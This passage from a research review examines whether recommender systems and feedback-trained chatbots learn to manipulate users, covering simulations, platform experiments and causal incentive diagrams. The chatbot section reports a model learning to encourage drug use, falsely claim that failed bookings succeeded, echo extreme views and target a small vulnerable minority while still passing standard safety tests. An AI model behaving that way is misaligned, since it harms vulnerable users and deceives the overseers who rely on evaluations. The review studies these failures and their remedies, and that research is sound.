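The network's objective is to predict the current click. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training, which selects networks for accuracy, and 20 without. Selection made the predictions improve faster, but it also made the user base and the users' interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

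The outer loop increased the shift only at some levels of performance. Among networks that were less than about 60% accurate, those with population-based training caused less shift than the others. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only strong predictors could detect the incentive. The results also depended on starting with a fairly even mix of users and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

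Context swapping is meant to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner changes one environment, the next learner there gets the benefits. In both tests, this reduced undesired behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, though small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news service, it had no clear effect on the shift. The copies there develop different audiences, so a network that suits one may not suit the next.

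The failure also makes the news results harder to interpret. In the simpler tests, the behaviour largely disappeared when swapping removed the incentive, which is good evidence that the incentive caused it. There is no such check for the news service, where users' interests would change even if the network had no incentive to change them.

### A click-maximiser that doesn't polarise

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) gives two examples that it doesn't simulate. In the first, fans of Band C listen to the most music, and people who come to like Band B also come to like Band C. A music recommender trained to increase listening could therefore manipulate people who like neither band by pushing Band B on them. In the second, users of a film service tire of too many horror films in a row, so the recommender needs a record of their past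 reactions to learn about preferences it can't see.

The simulation that Sparr did run is about politics. Each user has a belief between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right), and each post has a position on the same scale. If d is the post's position minus the user's belief, the belief moves in proportion to

d(1 − d²).

A post less than 1 away from the user's belief moves that belief toward it, and a more distant post moves it away. For a user at 0.3, a post at 0.6 gives 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.27, and a post at −0.9 gives −1.2 × (−0.44) = 0.53, so both move the user to the right. Other factors, including how engaged the user is, scale the change. Users who see too many posts they don't click on may leave.

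Sparr tested five recommenders on 1,000 users, showing each user up to 500 posts. Three were neural networks trained by a form of Q-learning, with rewards for clicks on different kinds of post. The simple rule in the second row tries various posts and then shows whichever kind has the highest click rate.

| Recommender | Clicks that earned a reward | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|---|
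| Random | None (untrained) | 0.17 | 100% |
| Simple rule | None (untrained) | 0.61 | 20% |
| Trained on all clicks | All | 0.60 | 15% |
| Trained to polarise | Far left and far right | 0.59 | 18% |
| Trained to depolarise | Lean left, centre and lean right | 0.51 | 23% |

The polarising recommender pushed users towards the two extremes, often by starting with mild posts close to a user's views and moving on to extreme ones once the user was engaged. The depolarising recommender pulled most users towards the middle. Sparr chose the rewards to produce these changes, so the results show that a recommender can learn to shift users' hidden beliefs when rewarded for it, but not that one would do so to get more clicks.

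The recommender trained on all clicks is a better test of that, and it didn't polarise users the way Kasirzadeh and Evans's did. It showed hardly any extreme posts, and users gathered around two moderate positions, one on each side. Sparr notes that the average distance between users may have grown, but fewer of them held extreme views.

Sparr says this recommender had no incentive to shift beliefs, but a causal influence diagram of the simulation would still have a path from posts through beliefs to later clicks. Opposing posts can provoke users in both Sparr's simulation and Kasirzadeh and Evans's, and the different results probably come from the click formulas. In Sparr's simulation, the chance of a click depends on how close the post is to the user's belief, so a moderate user shown moderate posts clicks as often as an extreme user shown extreme ones. Making users more extreme therefore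 brings the recommender little benefit. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, more partisan users click more, so the recommender benefits from provoking them.

### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) replaced the recommender with a chatbot in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A second language model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained the chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the replies with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

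The simulations used four settings. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. In the second, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and users disliked being told about the error. In the third, users asked political questions and liked replies that agreed with them. In the fourth, users asked for advice about trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and were happier with the rest of the conversation if they went ahead.

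The original model had safety training and behaved well in almost all of these conversations, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, agree with extreme political views and leave out the risks of harmful choices. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Most of this isn't user tampering, because the chatbot doesn't need to change what anyone wants. The therapy and political conversations each have only one reply, and the chatbot gets a good rating by going along with a wish or opinion the user already has. In the booking conversations, it exploits what the user can't see, which is closer to tampering with the inputs to a reward function.

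The advice conversations come closest to user tampering. The chatbot's reply affects the user's decision, the decision affects how the user feels, and that feeling affects the next rating. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, because users always have a good experience when they make the harmful choice.

The other settings also depend on users who reward bad behaviour. To see how many such users it takes, Williams and colleagues mixed vulnerable therapy users with users who rated the chatbot sensibly. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. The background information described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held even when it didn't describe them as gullible. The chatbot still needs some clue to tell the groups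 apart.

A chatbot can learn to encourage drug use even though most people wouldn't praise a therapist for doing so. A small minority of users who would praise it is enough, at least if the chatbot can recognise them. This targeting also makes the problem harder to detect. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

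Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop it in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

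These conversations lasted only one or two steps, while a recommender may influence someone for years. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the chatbots were not much more harmful than before. They expect better training methods to make longer-term manipulation more effective, but their experiments don't test that.

### What hand-written users can tell us

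In all of these studies, the researchers decided how users would react. Krueger and colleagues emphasise that they built the shift into their news service. Kasirzadeh and Evans say they wanted an effect that the recommender could exploit if it found it, and weren't trying to simulate polarisation accurately. Williams and colleagues wrote prompts instead of equations, but their prompts still determined which users would approve of harmful replies.

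The simulations can show whether a given algorithm finds a way to change preferences when we know one exists, but not whether real recommendations change real preferences or whether a platform would profit if they did. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned from clicks alone to change something it never observed, even though this reduced clicks for several posts. A recommender therefore doesn't need a model of human psychology to manipulate its users. Krueger and colleagues' two tests are similarly strong evidence that a myopic objective doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, because a counterexample doesn't have to be realistic to disprove a guarantee.

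The particular strategy a recommender learns is much less informative, because it follows from how the simulated users are assumed to react. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender shows users posts they disagree with because those posts make them more partisan. In Krueger and colleagues' news service, showing an article increases interest in similar articles, so a recommender could make its users more predictable by repeatedly showing them similar articles. If opposing posts instead made Kasirzadeh and Evans's users slightly less partisan, showing those posts would reduce clicks both now and later, and the best policy would avoid them.

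The evidence for the backlash is mixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans, like Sparr, rely on a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues, which found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation. Sparr contrasts this with a 2021 experiment by Levy, which gave people an incentive to like partisan news outlets on Facebook. In that experiment, exposure to opposing views reduced affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own side and the other side.

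Sparr suggests that the two findings may be compatible, because Bail and colleagues measured people's political positions and Levy measured their feelings about the other side. People could move further apart on the issues while disliking each other less. But a recommender that maximises clicks gains from a backlash only if people then click more on posts from their own side, and neither finding shows that they do.

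The size of the effect matters as well as its direction. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, ten opposing posts raise the strong left user's click rate on left-wing posts from 0.40 to about 0.68, which would be a remarkably fast change in a real person. If each opposing post raised the rate by 0.5% instead of 5.5%, the first would raise the chance of each later click by only 0.002. Making up for the 0.3 clicks lost by showing it would then take 150 later posts, so a 30-post episode would be too short.

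A real feed can easily run to 150 posts, but the recommender would also have to detect such a small effect among all the other reasons people click. Sparr points out that this makes slow changes in preferences hard to learn from. To address this, Mladenov and colleagues proposed in 2019 to repeat the same action for several steps so that its effect is easier to detect. Developers might adopt a method like this to improve long-term satisfaction, but it could also make manipulation easier to learn.

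How a platform trains its recommender also affects what the recommender can learn. Testing policies on real users is expensive and can annoy them, so developers often train on past data or in a simulator. If the simulated users have fixed preferences, the recommender can't learn during training that its posts change preferences, even if they do in reality. If the simulated users react to posts differently from real users, it may learn a manipulation that doesn't work on real users. Researchers face the same problem when they use simulated users to test remedies, such as penalising preference shifts or training recommenders to ignore what they gain from those shifts.

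Sparr proposes making the simulated belief changes smaller and the clicks less frequent until a recommender can no longer feasibly learn deliberate manipulation. Repeating this with a recommender that only maximises clicks would give a threshold that researchers could compare with measurements of real users.

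## What do studies of real platforms and users show?

Researchers studying real platforms have to measure how users react to posts, whereas in simulations they decide it themselves. Three claims are easy to confuse when reading the results of these studies. The weakest is that a recommender has an *effect* on people, meaning that they end up with different opinions or tastes than another feed would have given them. This is a *side effect* if the recommender would have picked the same posts even if they changed nobody, and it is *incentive-driven* if the recommender picks those posts because changed users bring it more reward.

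The news feed example shows how alike incentive-driven effects and side effects can look. The effect on opinion is incentive-driven in the original version, but a side effect in the version where clicks depend only on the posts. Suppose researchers randomly assigned mild users to the click-maximising recommender or to a neutral feed. In both versions, they would find strong opinions in 80% of one group and 10% of the other, and 0.20 more clicks per user in the recommender group.

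An experiment on users can establish an effect, but explaining that effect also requires evidence about the recommender, starting with what it learns to maximise.

### What companies train recommenders to maximise

*Impatient Bandits* (2025), which covers work at Spotify, describes ranking items by the user's predicted immediate reaction as common in the industry. Twitter's ranking worked roughly like this in April 2023. It predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). If each tweet counts as one step, no causal path runs from the choice of tweet through the user's later preferences to this objective.

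Other companies do look further ahead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a YouTube recommender from 2019 the cleanest public case of reinforcement learning inside a production system. Its state summarised the user's watch history, and its action was to choose one video from about a million. It chose which videos went on to the ranking stage but did not choose the final page, and YouTube judged it on the time users spent watching. It could observe a reward only when a real user saw a real video, so it couldn't generate its own practice data and had to learn from logs of what other recommenders had shown. Such a learner could discover that slowly changing users increases its reward only if that strategy appeared in the logs.

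YouTube later deployed a system that *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes as directly optimising long-term user satisfaction. The system takes predictions of short-term behaviour as input and produces a whole list of recommendations.

Spotify's version makes the path through the user unusually explicit. To optimise listening over months, its engineers began with a general reinforcement learning model and simplified it by assuming that recommendations help in the long run mainly by forming habits, such as returning to the same podcast. One model predicts whether a user will try an item, and a "stickiness" model predicts how strong the resulting habit will be. In a causal influence diagram, the habit would lie on a path that the designers deliberately included from the recommendation to later listening, so the graph would admit an instrumental control incentive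 on the habit. Most people would not call it manipulation if someone gets into the habit of listening to a podcast they enjoy, but the objective doesn't distinguish that habit from one the listener regrets.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has used reinforcement learning to estimate the value of lasting relationships between users and content authors. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a deployment that aimed to raise revenue from live streams. When the company tried the method on its short-video feed in late 2024, with a fifth of users in the treatment group, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. According to the paper, even a 0.02% gain in retention is highly significant at Kuaishou's scale.

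A ranker can also count delayed behaviour without planning a sequence of recommendations. Pinterest engineers added predictions of whether users would come back to saved items on the same day or within seven days. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, in which clicks on revisited items rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. The delay here is of the same kind as in the return visits discussed earlier.

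### Selection by A/B test

The objectives that matter include both the training reward and the measures companies use to decide which recommenders to keep. Companies usually decide with an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to the new version and compares them with everyone else. Kuaishou's OneRec uses reinforcement learning to fit its output to users' preferences, but the primary measures in its week-long test were time spent in the app and seven-day retention, according to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). The company used the same measures to test a later component that reorders the feed, and its *SWIM* paper (2026) reports gains of 0.351% in time spent and 0.048% in seven-day retention.

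Comparing versions of a recommender and keeping the one that brings more people back is an outer loop like those Krueger and colleagues tested, so it could favour recommenders that change users in ways that make them return. But a week-long test can reward only changes that have this effect within a week. If a shift in someone's politics takes months to increase their use of an app, neither the test nor a learner with a one-session horizon will detect the increase.

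A/B tests can also reveal side effects. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the second version of OneRec raised likes, follows, comments and forwards by 9.6% to 29.2%. But views of "cold-start" videos, which have little viewing history, fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on a lighter version of it. This drop doesn't tell us whether users' own tastes have narrowed.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

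In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations change opinions. They built a website that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In three of them, participants watched one video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more. After each video, the site recommended four others. A balanced version offered two from each side of the debate, and a slanted version offered three that agreed with the last video and one that didn't.

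The slanted version changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than under the balanced version, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and almost all the comparisons showed no significant difference. The two exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations shifted the opinions of conservatives by 0.03 and those of moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

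The fourth experiment tested the idea of a "rabbit hole" by showing participants a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity made no detectable difference. Moderates were somewhat affected by whether they watched liberal or conservative videos, so the method could detect persuasion.

These results count against the claim that slanted recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people. They provide little evidence about small groups of susceptible users, or about years of use, since the average session lasted 23 minutes. The recommendations also ignored each participant's viewing history. Because the site followed a fixed rule and did not learn, the experiments test whether recommendations have an effect, but not whether a learning system would choose recommendations to produce that effect.

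### Ranking by engagement on Twitter

Milli and colleagues studied how Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets. In February 2023, they collected the top ten tweets the platform's algorithm had selected for each of 806 users and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological list (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Reading them made users feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18.

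The study by Milli and colleagues is good evidence that ranking by engagement selects divisive posts, and that people react to those posts as they read them. It isn't evidence of lasting change, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge. The results can also be explained without assuming that the ranker has an incentive to change anyone. If people already tend to reply to angry tweets, a ranker that predicts replies will show them angry tweets, and any lasting hostility would be a side effect.

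When Milli and colleagues instead ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell. But most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

### Reranking feeds on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, measured change over a longer period. They recruited 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election to install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. For a week after three days of normal use, the extension moved these posts down one group's feed and added more of them to another's. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

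Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer, and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The extra hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but their emotions did not differ significantly after the week ended.

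So the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents, at least for a week. But the researchers chose the order, and X's own algorithm may have different effects.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between its algorithm and a chronological feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to keep to one of the two, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. The results depended on which feed people had used before:

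| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The figures are percentage-point differences from people who stayed on their original feed. All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Neither change had a significant effect on which party people supported or on their hostility to the other side.

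The accounts people followed help explain the difference. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and people who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. Posts from those accounts would still appear in a chronological feed if the algorithm were later switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss changes the algorithm has already caused. This may also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which academics ran with Meta during the 2020 election, found no political effect from switching to a chronological feed.

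The results for switching the algorithm on come from only roughly 1,200 people, the quarter or so of participants who had been using the chronological feed. They had chosen an unusual setting and may react differently from other users. The shift seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Gauthier and colleagues provide the best evidence here that a deployed recommender changed political opinions, but they don't show why it chose the posts that changed them. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, so the recommender may have chosen conservative posts because they attracted engagement. The researchers point out that the owner's preferences may also have mattered. In either case, the recommender needn't have gained any extra reward from changing opinions.

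### Do changed opinions pay?

An incentive-driven effect requires the recommender's reward to rise *because* people have changed. People who switched to X's algorithm used the site more and became more conservative, but they might have used it just as much if their opinions had stayed the same, for example because the new accounts they followed kept them there.

In the YouTube experiments, the slant sometimes had a large effect on watch time with little change in opinion. It increased viewing by 7.3 minutes in one experiment, among moderates who had started with a liberal video, and reduced it by 4.9 minutes in another, among moderates who had started with a conservative one. A recommender that maximised watch time would take the slant into account in both cases, but mostly because of what people already enjoyed watching.

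Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked and shared posts. This suggests that making people more hostile brings no large benefit within a week, but it doesn't rule out a benefit big enough to matter to a platform. The share rate was 1.07% among people who saw extra hostile posts and 0.52% in their control group, and the study was too small to distinguish even this doubling from chance. Kuaishou, by contrast, considers a 0.02% change in retention important and can measure it on millions of people.

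*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to testing an objective because it varied whether a ranking rewarded engagement. In a controlled experiment, combining rewards for engagement with personalisation increased both polarisation in what different audiences consumed and consumption of extreme content. This links the objective to what people read, but a ranking that promotes popular items can have this effect even if changing people's views does nothing to further its objective.

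### A test for incentive-driven effects

Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering suggests that the right comparison is between the deployed recommender and one trained as if recommendations did not affect later preferences. The second recommender would show mild users neutral posts in the original news feed, but would still show them provocative posts in the version where clicks depend only on the posts. The comparison therefore separates two cases that look identical in an experiment on users.

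A company could attempt this in four steps:

1. Randomise some recommendations and survey users over time, to estimate how posts change preferences.
2. Build a model of users from those estimates, and a copy in which preferences don't respond to posts.
3. Train the recommender several times in each model.
4. Compare what the resulting policies show to the same users.

The company would also have to check that training in the first model produces something like the deployed recommender. If it doesn't, the company may learn nothing about the real system from a difference between the two models. The survey in the first step is also hard, because preferences change slowly and for many reasons unrelated to the feed.

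An easier option is to compare a recommender that plans ahead with one that doesn't. Ben Ayed and colleagues compared the two on 40 million users and found that planning within a session increased the number of videos watched by 8.85%. If a company also surveyed both groups about their interests and opinions, it could see whether planning changes people more. A difference would suggest that it does but wouldn't prove it, because a recommender that plans ahead may also choose different posts to avoid boring people. Finding no difference wouldn't rule it out, because the simpler recommender may have been selected in earlier A/B tests because it changes users too.

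Outside researchers can do part of this work. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) write that platforms "hold the sole power" to study the effects of ranking, and offer their browser extension as a way around that. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used an extension for months to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, and could add posts as well as reorder them. Of the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week after enrolling in the summer of 2024, 5,294 still had it the following January.

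Researchers could use a similar extension to test whether changing people's opinions makes them use the platform more. They could alter some people's feeds for several weeks, restore the normal feed, and then compare those people's use of the platform with a control group's. If it was no higher, the recommender would have little to gain from that change in opinion. If it was higher, the researchers would still have to rule out other explanations, such as new habits or newly followed accounts.

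But an extension can't retrain the platform's recommender. Retraining it requires the company's logs of what users saw and did, its training code and its exact reward. X published its ranking source code in 2023, which helps outsiders work out the reward but doesn't include the logs. Outsiders would therefore need a platform's cooperation to run the full comparison, like the cooperation Meta gave academics in 2020.

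## Does rewarding predicted clicks remove the incentive?

A company can try to remove a recommender's incentive to change users' opinions without first proving that the recommender acts on it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) proposes doing this by changing the reward. The company would train a separate model of the user's preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks the user makes.

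### The path that the redesign cuts

In the original diagram of the feed, the posts affect the click both directly and through the user's later opinion. In the new diagram, the utility node is the predicted click, which depends on the posts and on a model of the user's original opinion. The recommender also observes this model. The posts still affect the later opinion, but no arrow leads from that opinion to the utility. By the path test, the recommender therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the later opinion. It still has an incentive on predicted clicks, which designers want because it makes the recommender look for posts that suit the user.

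For a user who arrives with a mild opinion, an accurate model predicts a click probability of 0.40 for neutral posts and 0.30 for provocative posts. The recommender therefore shows neutral posts, and 10% of mild users develop strong opinions instead of 80%. Users who arrive with strong opinions still see provocative posts, because their predicted click probability is 0.70 for provocative posts and 0.60 for neutral ones.

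Observing the user's original opinion now helps the recommender, though it didn't under the old reward. Suppose again that half of the users arrive with strong opinions. A recommender that can tell the two groups apart averages (0.40 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.55 predicted clicks, while one that can't averages 0.50 with either batch.

The company pays for this in real clicks, losing 0.20 per mild user.

### Two predictors with the same diagram

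Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this conclusion depends on how engineers build the click predictor, which the diagram doesn't show. (Everitt is an author of both papers.) Engineers commonly fit the predictor to past clicks. But if past users changed their minds after seeing provocative posts and then clicked more, the training data already includes that effect.

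In the feed, a predictor fitted to the logged clicks of mild users estimates 0.42 clicks for neutral posts and 0.62 for provocative ones. A recommender that maximises these predictions shows provocative posts to every mild user, as it did when it was rewarded for real clicks. Yet the diagram is unchanged, because the predicted click still depends on the posts and on the model of the original opinion. Only the function that combines them has changed.

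The theorem about instrumental control incentives still holds here. If we could keep one provoked user's opinion mild, the recommender would still receive a reward of 0.62 for that user, because the predictor's output doesn't depend on what happens to them. By the formal definition, then, the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on the user's later opinion. But its choice of posts can still be related to how those posts affect opinion.

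Everitt and colleagues anticipated the problem in their text, warning that the predictor must estimate what the original user would click on, without including changes caused by earlier posts. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that Everitt and colleagues probably meant this. The two papers therefore don't disagree about whether the redesign can work, but Kenton and colleagues object that the diagram alone doesn't show whether a particular version does.

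Engineers could easily choose the predictor that restores the manipulation, because it looks better on the usual test. It exactly matches the logged clicks of mild users, while the predictor of the original user is off by 0.02 for neutral posts and by 0.32 for provocative ones.

### Drawing the rules as well as the variables

Kenton and colleagues use a mechanised causal graph to show the difference between the two predictors. This graph adds a node for each variable's mechanism, the rule that produces the variable. For a chance or utility node, the mechanism is a function or a set of probabilities. For a decision, it is the policy. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first would change the second.

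Their simplest example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the cheese were usually on the left instead, a mouse that knew this would go left. The graph therefore has an arrow from the rule that places the cheese to the mouse's policy.

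The mouse needs a chance to learn about the change. Moving the cheese for every run lets the mouse adapt, whereas moving it once, after the mouse has settled on a habit, leaves the habit unchanged. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By their definition, the agent in most reinforcement learning is the whole training process, because a finished policy no longer adapts.

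We can apply the same test to the feed. Let q be the chance that provocative posts give a mild user a strong opinion, which has been 0.8 so far. Mild users then click on provocative posts at a rate of

0.30(1 − q) + 0.70q = 0.30 + 0.40q.

Now change q, collect new logs, refit the predictor and retrain the recommender:

| q | Predictor of the original user (neutral, provocative) | Posts shown | Predictor fitted to logs (neutral, provocative) | Posts shown |
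|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40, 0.30 | Neutral | 0.42, 0.30 | Neutral |
| 0.2 | 0.40, 0.30 | Neutral | 0.42, 0.38 | Neutral |
| 0.5 | 0.40, 0.30 | Neutral | 0.42, 0.50 | Provocative |
| 0.8 | 0.40, 0.30 | Neutral | 0.42, 0.62 | Provocative |

With the predictor fitted to logs, the recommender starts to provoke mild users when q rises above 0.3. With the other predictor, q makes no difference. The mechanised graph for the first case contains this path:

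rule for later opinion → rule for predicted clicks → policy

Kenton and colleagues interpret the path to mean that the recommender influences the user in a goal-directed way, because its behaviour adapts to how its posts change people. In the second case, the first arrow is missing.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering also relies on changing the rule for later opinion, by switching off the effect of posts. But that comparison requires refitting the predictor too. If the recommender is retrained with the old predictor, the recommender will still earn 0.62 for provocative posts, and the two policies will look the same.

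However, adaptation alone doesn't show that the influence is harmful. A recommender that lost reward for every opinion it changed would also adapt to q, by avoiding provocative posts when they were more likely to change people's minds.

### When to trust the path test

Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust graphical incentive analysis only when no arrows enter the mechanisms of chance and utility nodes. Policies may depend on these mechanisms, but the mechanisms must not depend on anything in the graph. They name several applications of incentive analysis that their argument puts in doubt, including work on reward tampering and user tampering. They also describe how a diagram can mislead us about actor-critic systems, in which one component evaluates another's actions.

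The doubt mainly concerns conclusions that an incentive is absent. The path Kasirzadeh and Evans found from recommendations through preferences to later clicks is still there if some rules also depend on others. Conclusions that a redesign is safe are more vulnerable, because they rely on the diagram showing every way an effect on the user could shape the policy.

Engineers fit a click predictor to people's behaviour, so its rule changes when that behaviour does. It therefore doesn't meet the assumption, which researchers often make, that mechanisms are independent. That assumption is reasonable for physical processes. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, countries differ in how high their land is, but the law relating altitude to temperature stays the same.

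Taken literally, the condition would also rule out the good predictor. If we add a node for real clicks to the diagram, any predictor fitted to data depends on the rule for real clicks, even if it uses only clicks that users made before their opinions changed. That dependence is harmless and is how the recommender learns what people like. To judge whether the recommender exploits changes of opinion, we need to know whether its policy depends on the rule for later opinion in particular.

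An ordinary causal influence diagram can show this if we draw where the predictor came from. Add a chance node for q, along with nodes for past users' opinions, their logged clicks and the fitted predictor. The recommender's training uses the predictor, so an information link runs from the predictor to the decision. With logged clicks, the diagram has this path:

q → past users' later opinions → logged clicks → predictor → posts

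The predictor also affects the utility, so its information link isn't useless. By Everitt and colleagues' existing theorem, the graph admits a response incentive on q. If the data come only from clicks that users made before their opinions changed, the path disappears, which removes the incentive. The analysis gives the right answer for both predictors, but only because we already knew to include q.

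*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a related criticism of the mechanised approach, arguing that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can appear with or without mechanism nodes, and their procedure for finding agents gives different answers in the two cases.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that mechanised graphs could support a more general incentive test that allows for dependent rules, but they leave this to future work. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) developed a version of these graphs for games in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. Their version adds arrows only into the nodes for decision rules, so it can't include an arrow into the rule for predicted clicks.

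Other papers on causal incentives address related questions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) proposes, as future work, using the graphs to compare the incentives of agents that follow different decision theories. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) classifies the ways of intervening in a game and uses them to evaluate and change the game's incentives in small teaching examples. The graphical test for intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) is the same as the test for instrumental control incentives, so it would find no intention to change opinions in the redesigned feed, whichever predictor the engineers used.

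### Predicting clicks on posts shown alone

Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it by itself. The predictor could then score a batch by adding up these estimates. Earlier posts couldn't raise the score of later ones, so a mild user would count as mild throughout the batch.

Ordinary logs contain few suitable observations. In a session of fifty posts, only the user's response to the first post comes before the session could have changed the user. A company could fit the predictor to first posts alone, but this would discard 98% of the data. It would also have to choose some first posts at random to learn about posts it rarely shows first.

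The data may not need to be perfectly clean. Suppose a fraction w of the observations come from mild users after the posts have had their effect. The predicted click rates are then 0.40 + 0.02w for neutral posts and 0.30 + 0.32w for provocative posts, so neutral posts still have the higher rate as long as w is below a third. A smaller gap between the posts' original click rates would lower that limit.

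The predictor's inputs can also bring the effect back. If a click predictor received a record of the user's latest reactions, as Pinterest's recommender does, and the record kept updating during the session, an angrier user would react differently and so change the predictions. The path from posts through opinion to reward would be open again, this time in the ordinary diagram. To close it, engineers would have to freeze the inputs at the start of the session.

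Scoring posts separately also removes effects that designers want to keep. A user who enjoys one video about sourdough may be bored by the tenth, and the second half of a story is more interesting to someone who has read the first half. A predictor that treats every post as the first one the user sees would miss both effects. Ideally, it would account for boredom but ignore changes of opinion. Path-specific objectives attempt to make this separation more exactly.

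Even a perfect predictor leaves an incentive to influence users' opinions if those opinions affect how many posts the recommender scores. Suppose mild users scroll through 10 posts, but provocative posts make them angry enough to stay for 20. The predicted click probability is only 0.30 for each provocative post, compared with 0.40 for each neutral one, but the total reward is higher: 20 × 0.30 = 6 for provocative posts and 10 × 0.40 = 4 for neutral posts. The recommender would therefore provoke users to keep them scrolling. Rewarding the average prediction per post would remove this particular advantage.

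### Keeping the model up to date

People also change for reasons unrelated to their feeds. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine a user who becomes interested in politics of their own accord and starts to click on the occasional political post. A recommender that relies on an old model of this user will still rarely show such posts, which serves the user poorly. In the running example, a user who independently develops a strong opinion would click on provocative posts 70% of the time, but the old model still predicts 30%, so the recommender shows neutral posts and gets clicks 60% of the time.

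The obvious remedy is to refit the model regularly, say every month. But if the recommender plans over several months, this creates a new path:

posts → opinion → next month's model → next month's predicted clicks

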